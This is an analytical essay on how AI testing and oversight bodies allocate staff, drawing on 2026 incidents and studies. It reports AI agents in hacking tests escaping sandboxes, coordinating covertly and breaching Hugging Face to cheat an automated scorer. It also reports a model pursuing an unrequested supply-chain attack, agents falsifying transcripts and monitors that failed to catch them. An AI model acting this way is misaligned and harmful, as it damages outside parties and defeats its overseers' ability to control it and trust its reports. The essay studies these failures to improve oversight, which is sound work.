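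AISI does not publish staff numbers by area, but its blog gives a rough idea of where the effort went. Of about 40 posts in the first ten months of 2026, at least eight were mainly about hacking or defending against it, while two were about biology and two about AI's influence on people. These counts understate the work on biology and chemistry, because AISI withholds details of it. In a more recent job advertisement, AISI describes a new team to study how AI agents could cause harm, on the grounds that researchers understand this risk much less well than hacking or biological weapons.

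The choice of models depends partly on the developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, some before release, which required the developer's agreement. It can test open-weight models without permission. In 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, testing closed models can also give defenders four to seven months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

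To test a model's hacking abilities, AISI first runs more than 80 automated tests, which it can run quickly on any model. Specialists in security and AI then work with the model to see how much it can do in expert hands. This order saves staff time, but the automated tests can't replace the specialists because the tests often fail to show the upper limit of a model's abilities.

Safeguard tests find problems unusually often. According to The New York Times, AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so finding a gap in another model would be no surprise. The useful results for a developer are the particular route through the safeguards, which it can try to close, and the effort AISI needed to find it. The institute's attackers took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT. If the next version took them six weeks, that would be a real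 improvement, even though AISI would still have found a gap in every model.

### The Mythos evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access. Six days after the announcement, it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

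The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The same attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

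Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the test but gives only a rough estimate of its success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a bank can't infer from the result whether Mythos could get past its security team. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly describes AISI's earlier tests as controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk.

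Anthropic had already made its April decision to withhold the model, so the evaluation was useful for other people's decisions. It showed companies with weak defences that they had reason to improve them soon, and it gave security agencies an outside check on Anthropic's claims. Some observers had suspected the company of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

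Repeated tests also help to show how much time defenders have. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A security agency planning a two-year programme would expect abilities to reach 8 times their starting level on the first estimate (three doublings) and more than 30 times on the second (about five doublings).

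### A test that reached real targets

In the summer of 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. AISI also described new security measures for its tests and the work still to be done on them.

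AISI had meanwhile begun to measure this behaviour in simulations, where it could do no damage. It tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside their task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests, so these rates don't apply directly to the public version.

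The incident gave the institute a reason to spend time on safer test environments, and the simulations gave developers a rate they could try to reduce in the next model. The incident also showed that the formula for expected harm averted leaves out any harm caused by the check itself. Suppose 100 runs of a hacking test avert 5 units of expected harm, and each run has a 1% chance of an escape that causes 2 units of harm. The runs then cause 2 units of expected harm, so their net benefit is 3. If engineers reduced the chance of an escape to 0.1%, the net benefit would rise to 4.8. Their work would add more than half the original net benefit without finding a fault in any model.

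### The American centre in 2026

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of the American centre in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute was acting director in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre kept testing them, and in July it and AISI published a joint assessment of an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K3, on AISI's website. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials have since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring the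 centre more influence and money.

The centre had little influence over the year's biggest decisions about AI models. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and that the centre's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little effect on it.

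### The value of a test nobody has to act on

The full weapons test in the worked example was worth 33 units if the developer would cancel the release after a bad result, and nothing if it would go ahead anyway. Usually there is some chance that somebody will act on a bad result, and the test's value is proportional to that chance. At 30%, it would be worth about 10 units.

Doubling the chance of action to 60% would double the test's value to about 20 units. Doubling the time spent on it from 19.6 to 39.2 staff-months would raise the chance of detection only from 86% to 98%, adding about 14% to its value. So once a test is fairly thorough, more authority helps much more than more staff. But for a very small team, going from two staff-months to four would raise the chance of detection from 18% to 33%, which is nearly as good as doubling the chance that somebody acts.

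AISI has no regulatory power either, but developers respond to its findings. Its red team, the staff who simulate attacks, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the weaknesses it reports and then tell it what they did. Transformer points out that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. The developers chose what to list, so this isn't a full count of either body's findings. Still, the evidence suggests that a test with no legal force behind it can lead to action when the tester has a good reputation and direct contact with the company's engineers.

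Publishing test results also makes action more likely, since customers, legislators and insurers can only respond to results they have seen. Full publication would sometimes help attackers, and AISI also keeps much of its research private. But it publishes summaries, such as the Mythos result, that show what a model can do without explaining how to do it. The American centre could do the same with little extra staff time, because it has already done the tests.

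The House bill would write the centre's duties into law. This would make the centre harder for a later administration to abolish, but would not oblige developers to follow its advice. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked in the same Associated Press report what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees or end the contract, while a public body with a legal right of access could keep testing.

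### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU has given its AI Office that right. The office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission. It can ask a developer for documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

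The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act is $1 million.

Requesting documents takes less staff time than running a test, so requesting them first makes sense for ordinary compliance. This order works badly when the developer hasn't noticed a dangerous capability, because the documents won't mention it. The Act therefore also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

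The Commission's earlier hiring suggests that the office will rely on outside experts for much of the testing. The Commission advertised 50 posts to enforce its rules for large online platforms, and Stein and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth were technical. Outside experts would let the office start sooner, but they would come from the same few organisations that developers already use. The office would therefore have to check for conflicts of interest and might have to wait until the experts were available.

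### Estimates of the staff a government needs

Stein and colleagues tried to estimate how many auditors a government needs by comparing nine existing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the harm to outsiders could be large, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were costly to verify. They also did more in industries with a few large firms. Where risks were lower and there were more firms, private auditors did most of the auditing under public supervision.

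For seven of the regimes, Stein and colleagues then scaled the number of public auditing staff to an industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for US generative AI in 2024.

| What the staff audit | Public staff in the US | Scaled to $25 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
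| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The aviation estimate, for example, divides 1,822 staff by $63 billion of revenue to get 29 staff per billion dollars, then multiplies by 25 to get about 720. Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction like the United States will need hundreds of public auditors if advanced AI is as risky and concentrated as the industries near the top of the table.

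They call this a first, simplistic estimate. They didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes works well, and they acknowledge that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. The estimate also depends heavily on which revenue is used. The nuclear figure uses the small market for cybersecurity at nuclear plants rather than the value of the electricity. If that electricity were worth $30 billion a year (an invented figure), the same 40 people would scale to only 33.

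AI revenue has since outgrown the $25 billion base. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion. OpenAI's had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). These are worldwide figures, so the comparison is loose. For the combined $105 billion, the medical-device ratio gives about 690 public auditors and the aviation ratio about 3,000.

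Those numbers are probably too high. Much of the growth must come from more people using the same few models, and a model with ten times as many users doesn't need ten times as many weapons tests. Monitoring and incident investigation are more likely to grow with use.

Estimating the staff each kind of audit needs seems a better method. Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how many people each kind would need within one to three years if the risks proved serious. The specialists estimated that a review of a company's risk management would need one or two people for up to four weeks. Four kinds of model test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by experts, attempts to draw out hidden abilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society.

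Doing all four would take 40 to 400 staff-months per model. AISI's 100 technical staff supply 1,200 staff-months a year, enough for three to 30 models if they did nothing else. A team of 30, perhaps the size of the American centre, could cover one to nine. AISI tested its first 30 or so models with a smaller team (just over 30 researchers in May 2024), so it can't have tested them all as thoroughly as possible. The estimates are from 2024, and automation may since have reduced the work, but even a well-funded institute has to choose which models to examine closely.

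### Catastrophic risks or present harms

Critics object to the choice of risks as well as the number of staff. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the US administration treats model safety as a national security matter, and that this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The best argument for covering present harms is that they are certain. A biased hiring tool is rejecting applicants now, auditors know how to detect the bias, and the employer can stop using the tool immediately. Any estimate of the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon is a guess, and testers may not recognise the ability when they see it. Security work also happens largely in secret, so people harmed by its priorities can't easily challenge them.

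On the other side, a large enough catastrophe would outweigh a great many ordinary harms and be irreversible. A government institute can also draw on intelligence agencies, handle classified information and test some models before release. Courts, equality regulators and journalists can't test an unreleased model for weapons knowledge, but they can all pursue a discriminatory employer.

Looking at how the whole country allocates its staff narrows the two sides' disagreement about a single institute. In the worked example, the possible loss from the weapons capability was 200 times the loss from the biased hiring tool. Even so, after about three staff-months on the weapons test, the first day on the bias audit would avert more harm than another day of weapons testing. A country that did no bias audits would be wasting some staff time, but people other than its weapons testers could do them.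 The two tasks compete for money and for engineers who could do either.

The argument for a specialised institute therefore depends on whether another body has the means to deal with present harms, which is doubtful in Britain. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has £17.1 million a year for all its work, about a quarter of AISI's budget. If AISI lent it five engineers, the commission would gain 60 staff-months a year and AISI would lose at most 5% of its technical capacity. The government could also fund five new posts at the commission, though at AISI's top salary they would cost £725,000 a year, more than 4% of the commission's budget.

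Some work already serves both purposes. AISI tests whether models help with fraud and works to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Both hurt people today, and AISI includes them because they are crimes. Discrimination by software is often illegal too, but it usually comes from an employer's careless use of a tool rather than from an attacker, so an institute that looks for attackers is unlikely to find it.

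## Staffing before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real targets during tests by both the UK institute and OpenAI. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of the company's live systems, collected login credentials and copied private code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI realised that its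 agents were probably responsible.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without direct internet access. A cybersecurity tool monitored the research network and alerted on-call staff. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for hacking requests because they would have hidden what the models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes three alerts.

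| Date | What set off the alert | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage caused by the agents' heavy activity | Found that agents had gained administrator access, took the affected software offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests within six hours and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

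An internal team had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on.

After the tests resumed, the agents reached the internet on 8 July. The next alert came more than 11 days later, triggered by an attack on OpenAI's own systems, not the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face breach about nine days after the first theft of the company's data.

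More people on call might not have helped, because staff had already seen the warning sign and nobody with the authority to act understood it. The staff who responded in June worked out that the agents were using a shared message board, but let the test continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how important the messages were. The same thing happened at Davis-Besse, where the resident inspector knew about the acid deposits but did not follow them up.

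OpenAI also used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had concentrated them on its employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may be less effective at catching a different one.

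### Measuring models and supervising tests

Brundage and colleagues found in their survey that outside evaluators had put most of their effort into measuring capabilities. Developers seem to have paid too little attention to supervising the tests. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company had relied largely on setting up each test environment correctly, and generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

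Before the breach, METR had already studied the alignment and monitoring of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic also monitored some high-risk tests as they ran.

Supervision failed, but the record does not show whether capability testing had taken staff away from it, because neither developer's account compares the staff time spent running tests with the time spent supervising them. Supervision could have failed even with plenty of staff if it was unclear who had the authority to stop a test.

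Poor test design also contributed. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the required route. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. If someone had removed those tasks before the run, fewer agents would have had a reason to leave the sandbox. Removing them is part of building the test, which is easy to postpone.

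### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, which is at most 18 person-days, or less than one staff-month, not counting any work they did elsewhere. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six were similar to questions METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the other.

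The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their published conclusions on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had selected.

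Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each contained just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take over 400 staff-months. The investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. At METR's top advertised salary, 18 days of an investigator's time would cost about $35,000, less than a tenth of the value of that computing.

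One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysts had lied. Their work was hard to check because they produced over a thousand pages.

Wijk and colleagues could still establish how the agents communicated and how the attack developed, and estimate that they had records of over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents. But they could not experiment on the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it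 was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that an investigation covering causes and remedies could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. More worryingly, they admit that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider whether developers would keep inviting outsiders.

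No such right existed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the breach did not even trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on frontier models, which covers a narrow set of incidents. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents.

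### How developers reassigned their staff

In early April, before the breach, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If each engineer spent two months on the effort, it took 300 staff-months. The effort did not close the gap in supervising evaluations, so the number of people moved was a poor measure of how well the company had covered its risks.

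OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three earlier incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In these incidents, the models had not needed to break out because a third party's test environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. The search was a productive use of staff time because it relied on existing evidence and required no new tests.

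Anthropic then halted hacking evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups and briefly paused its own. By the end of August both had resumed under stricter rules. Evaluators must now check that the test environment is isolated, have a model try to escape from it under supervision, confirm that the tasks are solvable and monitor every run. These steps seem worthwhile, but they take time. If they added two days to a ten-day evaluation, a team that used to complete 24 evaluations a year would complete only 20.

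Automated monitoring also creates work for people. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than staff could review the ones its monitors flagged. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the tasks. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying behaviour, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they should pause the activity. This corrects the decision of 27 June, when anyone who wanted to stop apparently had to prove the need to. But if monitors raised 40 alerts a day and each took half an hour to judge, reviewing them would take 20 hours of skilled work a day.

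### Embedded evaluators by December 2026

In September the heads of both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

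In a separate review, longer access allowed METR's staff to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work had begun well before the promise of embedded evaluators and was not part of it.

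METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be right, but outsiders have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. METR saw far more than the Hugging Face investigators did, but could show the public a smaller share of its best evidence.

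OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is 24 staff-months, as much as the whole team had in the worked allocation. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the four organisations credible and the projects valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI presents it as a first phase, so later agreements could go further.

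On 4 December, Mowshowitz still described OpenAI in *AI #197* as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". He also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay calling for legislation and setting out steps the company had taken on its own. Both companies had therefore begun to let evaluators in by early December, but under voluntary agreements.

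### The supply of private evaluators

METR is involved in much of this work. It took part in the Hugging Face investigation and agreed to do embedded work at both companies, and Anthropic planned to have it review the summer's other incidents. METR must staff all of this while continuing to measure capabilities. Eleven people contributed to the November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues, and METR had about 35 employees before its latest funding.

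That funding, about $71 million in commitments, should help, though METR must also find people to hire. A year earlier, METR had said that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The commitments are nearly five times that amount, but they may have to last several years.

The new agreements bring in other organisations, making oversight less dependent on METR. A company like Accenture can presumably assign more people than a small nonprofit, but its staff may need training to assess frontier models. Without new recruits, embedding mostly moves existing evaluators from testing many models to studying one company.

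Donors fund METR, while other evaluators are paid under contracts with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff.

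An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer's goodwill for access. Random assignment helped pollution auditors in Gujarat report honestly, but it would be hard to copy while developers choose which evaluators to admit. A simpler protection would be to set the redaction rules and the length of the visit before an evaluator starts, so that the developer can't cut the work short because of an unwelcome finding.

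Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo gains work if developers accept this, but the facts support it. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. An embedded evaluator might not have stopped the attack either, since OpenAI's own employees had seen the warnings. The evaluator would have needed access to the alerts and a way to report them to someone who could stop the test.

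Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. A mix seems better for a field this small, since outsiders could check whether embedded staff had become too close to the company.

### Correcting neglect or chasing one event

Moving staff to test supervision after July looks like an overdue correction. At three organisations, agents attacked real systems within a few months, for different immediate reasons. Agents exploited unknown software flaws at OpenAI, a third party left internet access open in Anthropic's case, and the British institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Because the failures took several forms at several organisations, they are unlikely to be isolated accidents. The search of old records at Anthropic also suggests that such incidents had seemed rare partly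 because nobody had looked for them.

The same events could lead managers to overreact. All three involved hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence about failures in biology, ordinary products or a developer's internal use of AI. OpenAI calls its case an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Publicity can also draw staff towards a risk after developers have fixed the worst of it, as known problems at other plants distracted the NRC from Davis-Besse.

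A manager can use the worked allocation to judge how far to adjust after a breach. Suppose she had thought there was a 90% chance that serious escapes happen in 1% of years and a 10% chance that they happen in 20% of years. She would have put the chance of a serious escape in the coming year at 2.9%. If one then happened that year, she should think the higher rate more likely than not, and her estimate for the next year would rise to about 14%, almost five times as high.

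Under the allocation rule, a fivefold increase in the chance of a fault adds at most ln(5)/a staff-months to a task, where a is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 0.5, that is about three staff-months, however large the possible loss. The breach therefore justifies a real increase in supervision, but not the transfer of a whole team. A manager who learned that her staff could not detect escapes should also revise the detection rate, and might do better to buy stronger monitoring before adding staff.

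Much of the correction is also temporary. Once engineers have rebuilt a sandbox and removed impossible tasks, maintenance takes fewer people than the initial repair. Anthropic's rule that teams could return after meeting set criteria is a sensible model, if someone also checks for risks the criteria left out. On balance, the evidence suggests that developers had neglected test supervision, but it does not show that supervision should permanently take staff from weapons testing or other work on rare dangers.

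### Keeping investigators in reserve

An organisation with no spare staff has to stop other work to investigate an incident. A reserve avoids this and need not be large. For example, an evaluator with 35 staff has 420 staff-months a year. If it expects two serious incidents a year, each needing five people for two months, the investigations would take 20 staff-months, or about 5% of the total.

If incidents occur at random at that rate, however, there is a 28% chance that another will begin during any two-month investigation. The evaluator could hold a second team in reserve or agree with other organisations to share investigators. Sharing would cost less, but it would fail if one fault hit several developers at once, as happened in the summer of 2026.

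Between incidents, reserve staff could search old test records for missed breaches or repair faulty tests, since they can stop either task at short notice. A separate budget, like that of Britain's new unit for agent incidents, would make it harder for managers to give them other deadlines.

The reserve also needs access arranged in advance. Nine days passed between OpenAI's discovery of the link to Hugging Face and its agreement with the investigators on 29 July. The two sides could have settled the scope, data, computing and redaction rules before any incident. The investigators could then have started sooner, while staff memories were fresh and OpenAI was still deciding which records to preserve.

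## Experiments on getting more from each auditor

To settle their access before an incident, investigators need to know what to ask for. A developer may refuse to show them a model's inner workings but agree to answer more test questions, and they need to judge whether that is a fair exchange. Goyal and colleagues measured such exchanges in simulated audits, where they could control what the auditor saw.

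### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues vary three of an auditor's resources: model access, data, and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's answer. The next level adds the model's confidence in that answer, and the highest adds the hidden layers, which hold the calculations between question and answer. Data is the number of queries the auditor can make. Compute is the size of the "probe", a small neural network trained to do the audit. The researchers pick a task with known answers, train probes with every combination of resources, and score each probe on new cases.

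Level curves connect the combinations of access and queries that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a curve runs from deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other without lowering the score. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, deeper access doesn't improve the audit.

The curves differed across the three tasks the researchers tried. For a fairness audit, they trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and used probes to estimate how far each model's average prediction differed between two groups. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the probe was reasonably large. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. We would expect deeper access to help little here, because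 the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it would score a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Probes given only the model's answer scored about 0.5 however many queries were used. Adding the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the scores little.

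The developer in this task cheated by substituting an input on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. In a cruder version, the developer used the nearest input with the opposite answer, and an auditor could detect the switch almost every time just by seeing the model's confidence. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on how much effort the developer will put into deceiving them.

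The third task, lie detection, used four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were trained on transcripts in which some of the models had followed an instruction to deceive the user. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90. When they also used the hidden layer closest to the output, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less.

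If an expert takes ten minutes to label a transcript as honest or a lie, labeling the extra 2,900 would take over 480 hours, or more than three staff-months. An auditor with all those labels would still do slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a view of a single hidden layer. But the trade-off between transcripts and access varies between models. For the Mistral model, more transcripts could make up for not seeing the hidden layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

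Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question from a user with harmful intentions. The probes for the Llama and Mistral models did no better than guessing on these lies. Training on more transcripts often made results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the first kind.

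These experiments are very different from an audit of a frontier developer. The models in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, and the largest probe for lie detection had about 30,000 parameters. The published level curves show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. A better method, though, might achieve more with the same resources. No human auditors took part, so the study doesn't show how an extra week of staff time compares with an extra hidden layer.

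### An overloaded reviewer

Even an auditor with excellent access can't find faults in cases that nobody has time to review. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated disaster where AI agents allocated scarce hospital beds. The patients came in pairs with identical medical needs, differing only in a detail such as nationality or religion. A decision was biased if paired patients got different outcomes.

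In one version, a single copy of the model GPT-4o-mini assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, nine copies divided the work, two of them as auditors. Across 2,304 pairs, splitting the work made no measurable difference to bias, which affected 6.9% of pairs with one agent and 6.1% with nine. But the single agent objected to well under 1% of its own decisions, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five policies they checked.

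Arslan then limited the auditors to one review per time step, and the share of biased cases they reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. They caught 85.7% of the bias in the cases they reviewed, compared with 81.6% without the limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of all biased outcomes that went unnoticed rose from 18.4% to 43.8%, almost entirely because the auditors reviewed fewer of the biased cases.

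Changing the order of the queue recovered most of the lost coverage. The auditors began with decisions that denied treatment or mentioned a protected characteristic in their reasoning, instead of taking cases as they arrived. With the same number of reviews, they reached 91.7% of biased cases (p = 0.028 for the increase). The share of bias they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2% (p = 0.092), but Arslan does not treat this gain as confirmed.

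These percentages imply small counts, with the limited auditors facing 32 biased pairs, reviewing 21 and catching 18. With so few cases, the true catch rate on reviewed pairs could be anywhere from about 65% to 95%, so a decline in review quality could have gone unnoticed. The limit also reduced the number of reviews without rushing any of them. A human auditor may hurry as files pile up, and research on human auditors under time pressure had originally led Arslan to expect quality to fall.

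A queue rule is easy to try, but it catches only the warning signs somebody has thought of. If an agent denied fewer patients outright and never mentioned religion in its reasoning, its biased decisions would move to the back of the queue. Workplace inspectors have the same problem when they choose which firms to inspect from injury records that the firms fill in themselves.

### Choosing which reports to handle

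A regulator that receives outside reports of AI problems also has a queue, and how it handles that queue may affect who reports in future. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulated a regulator that could handle about half of the work it received. Each month it got an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts. Expert reports took longest to handle and tended to describe rarer but more damaging problems.

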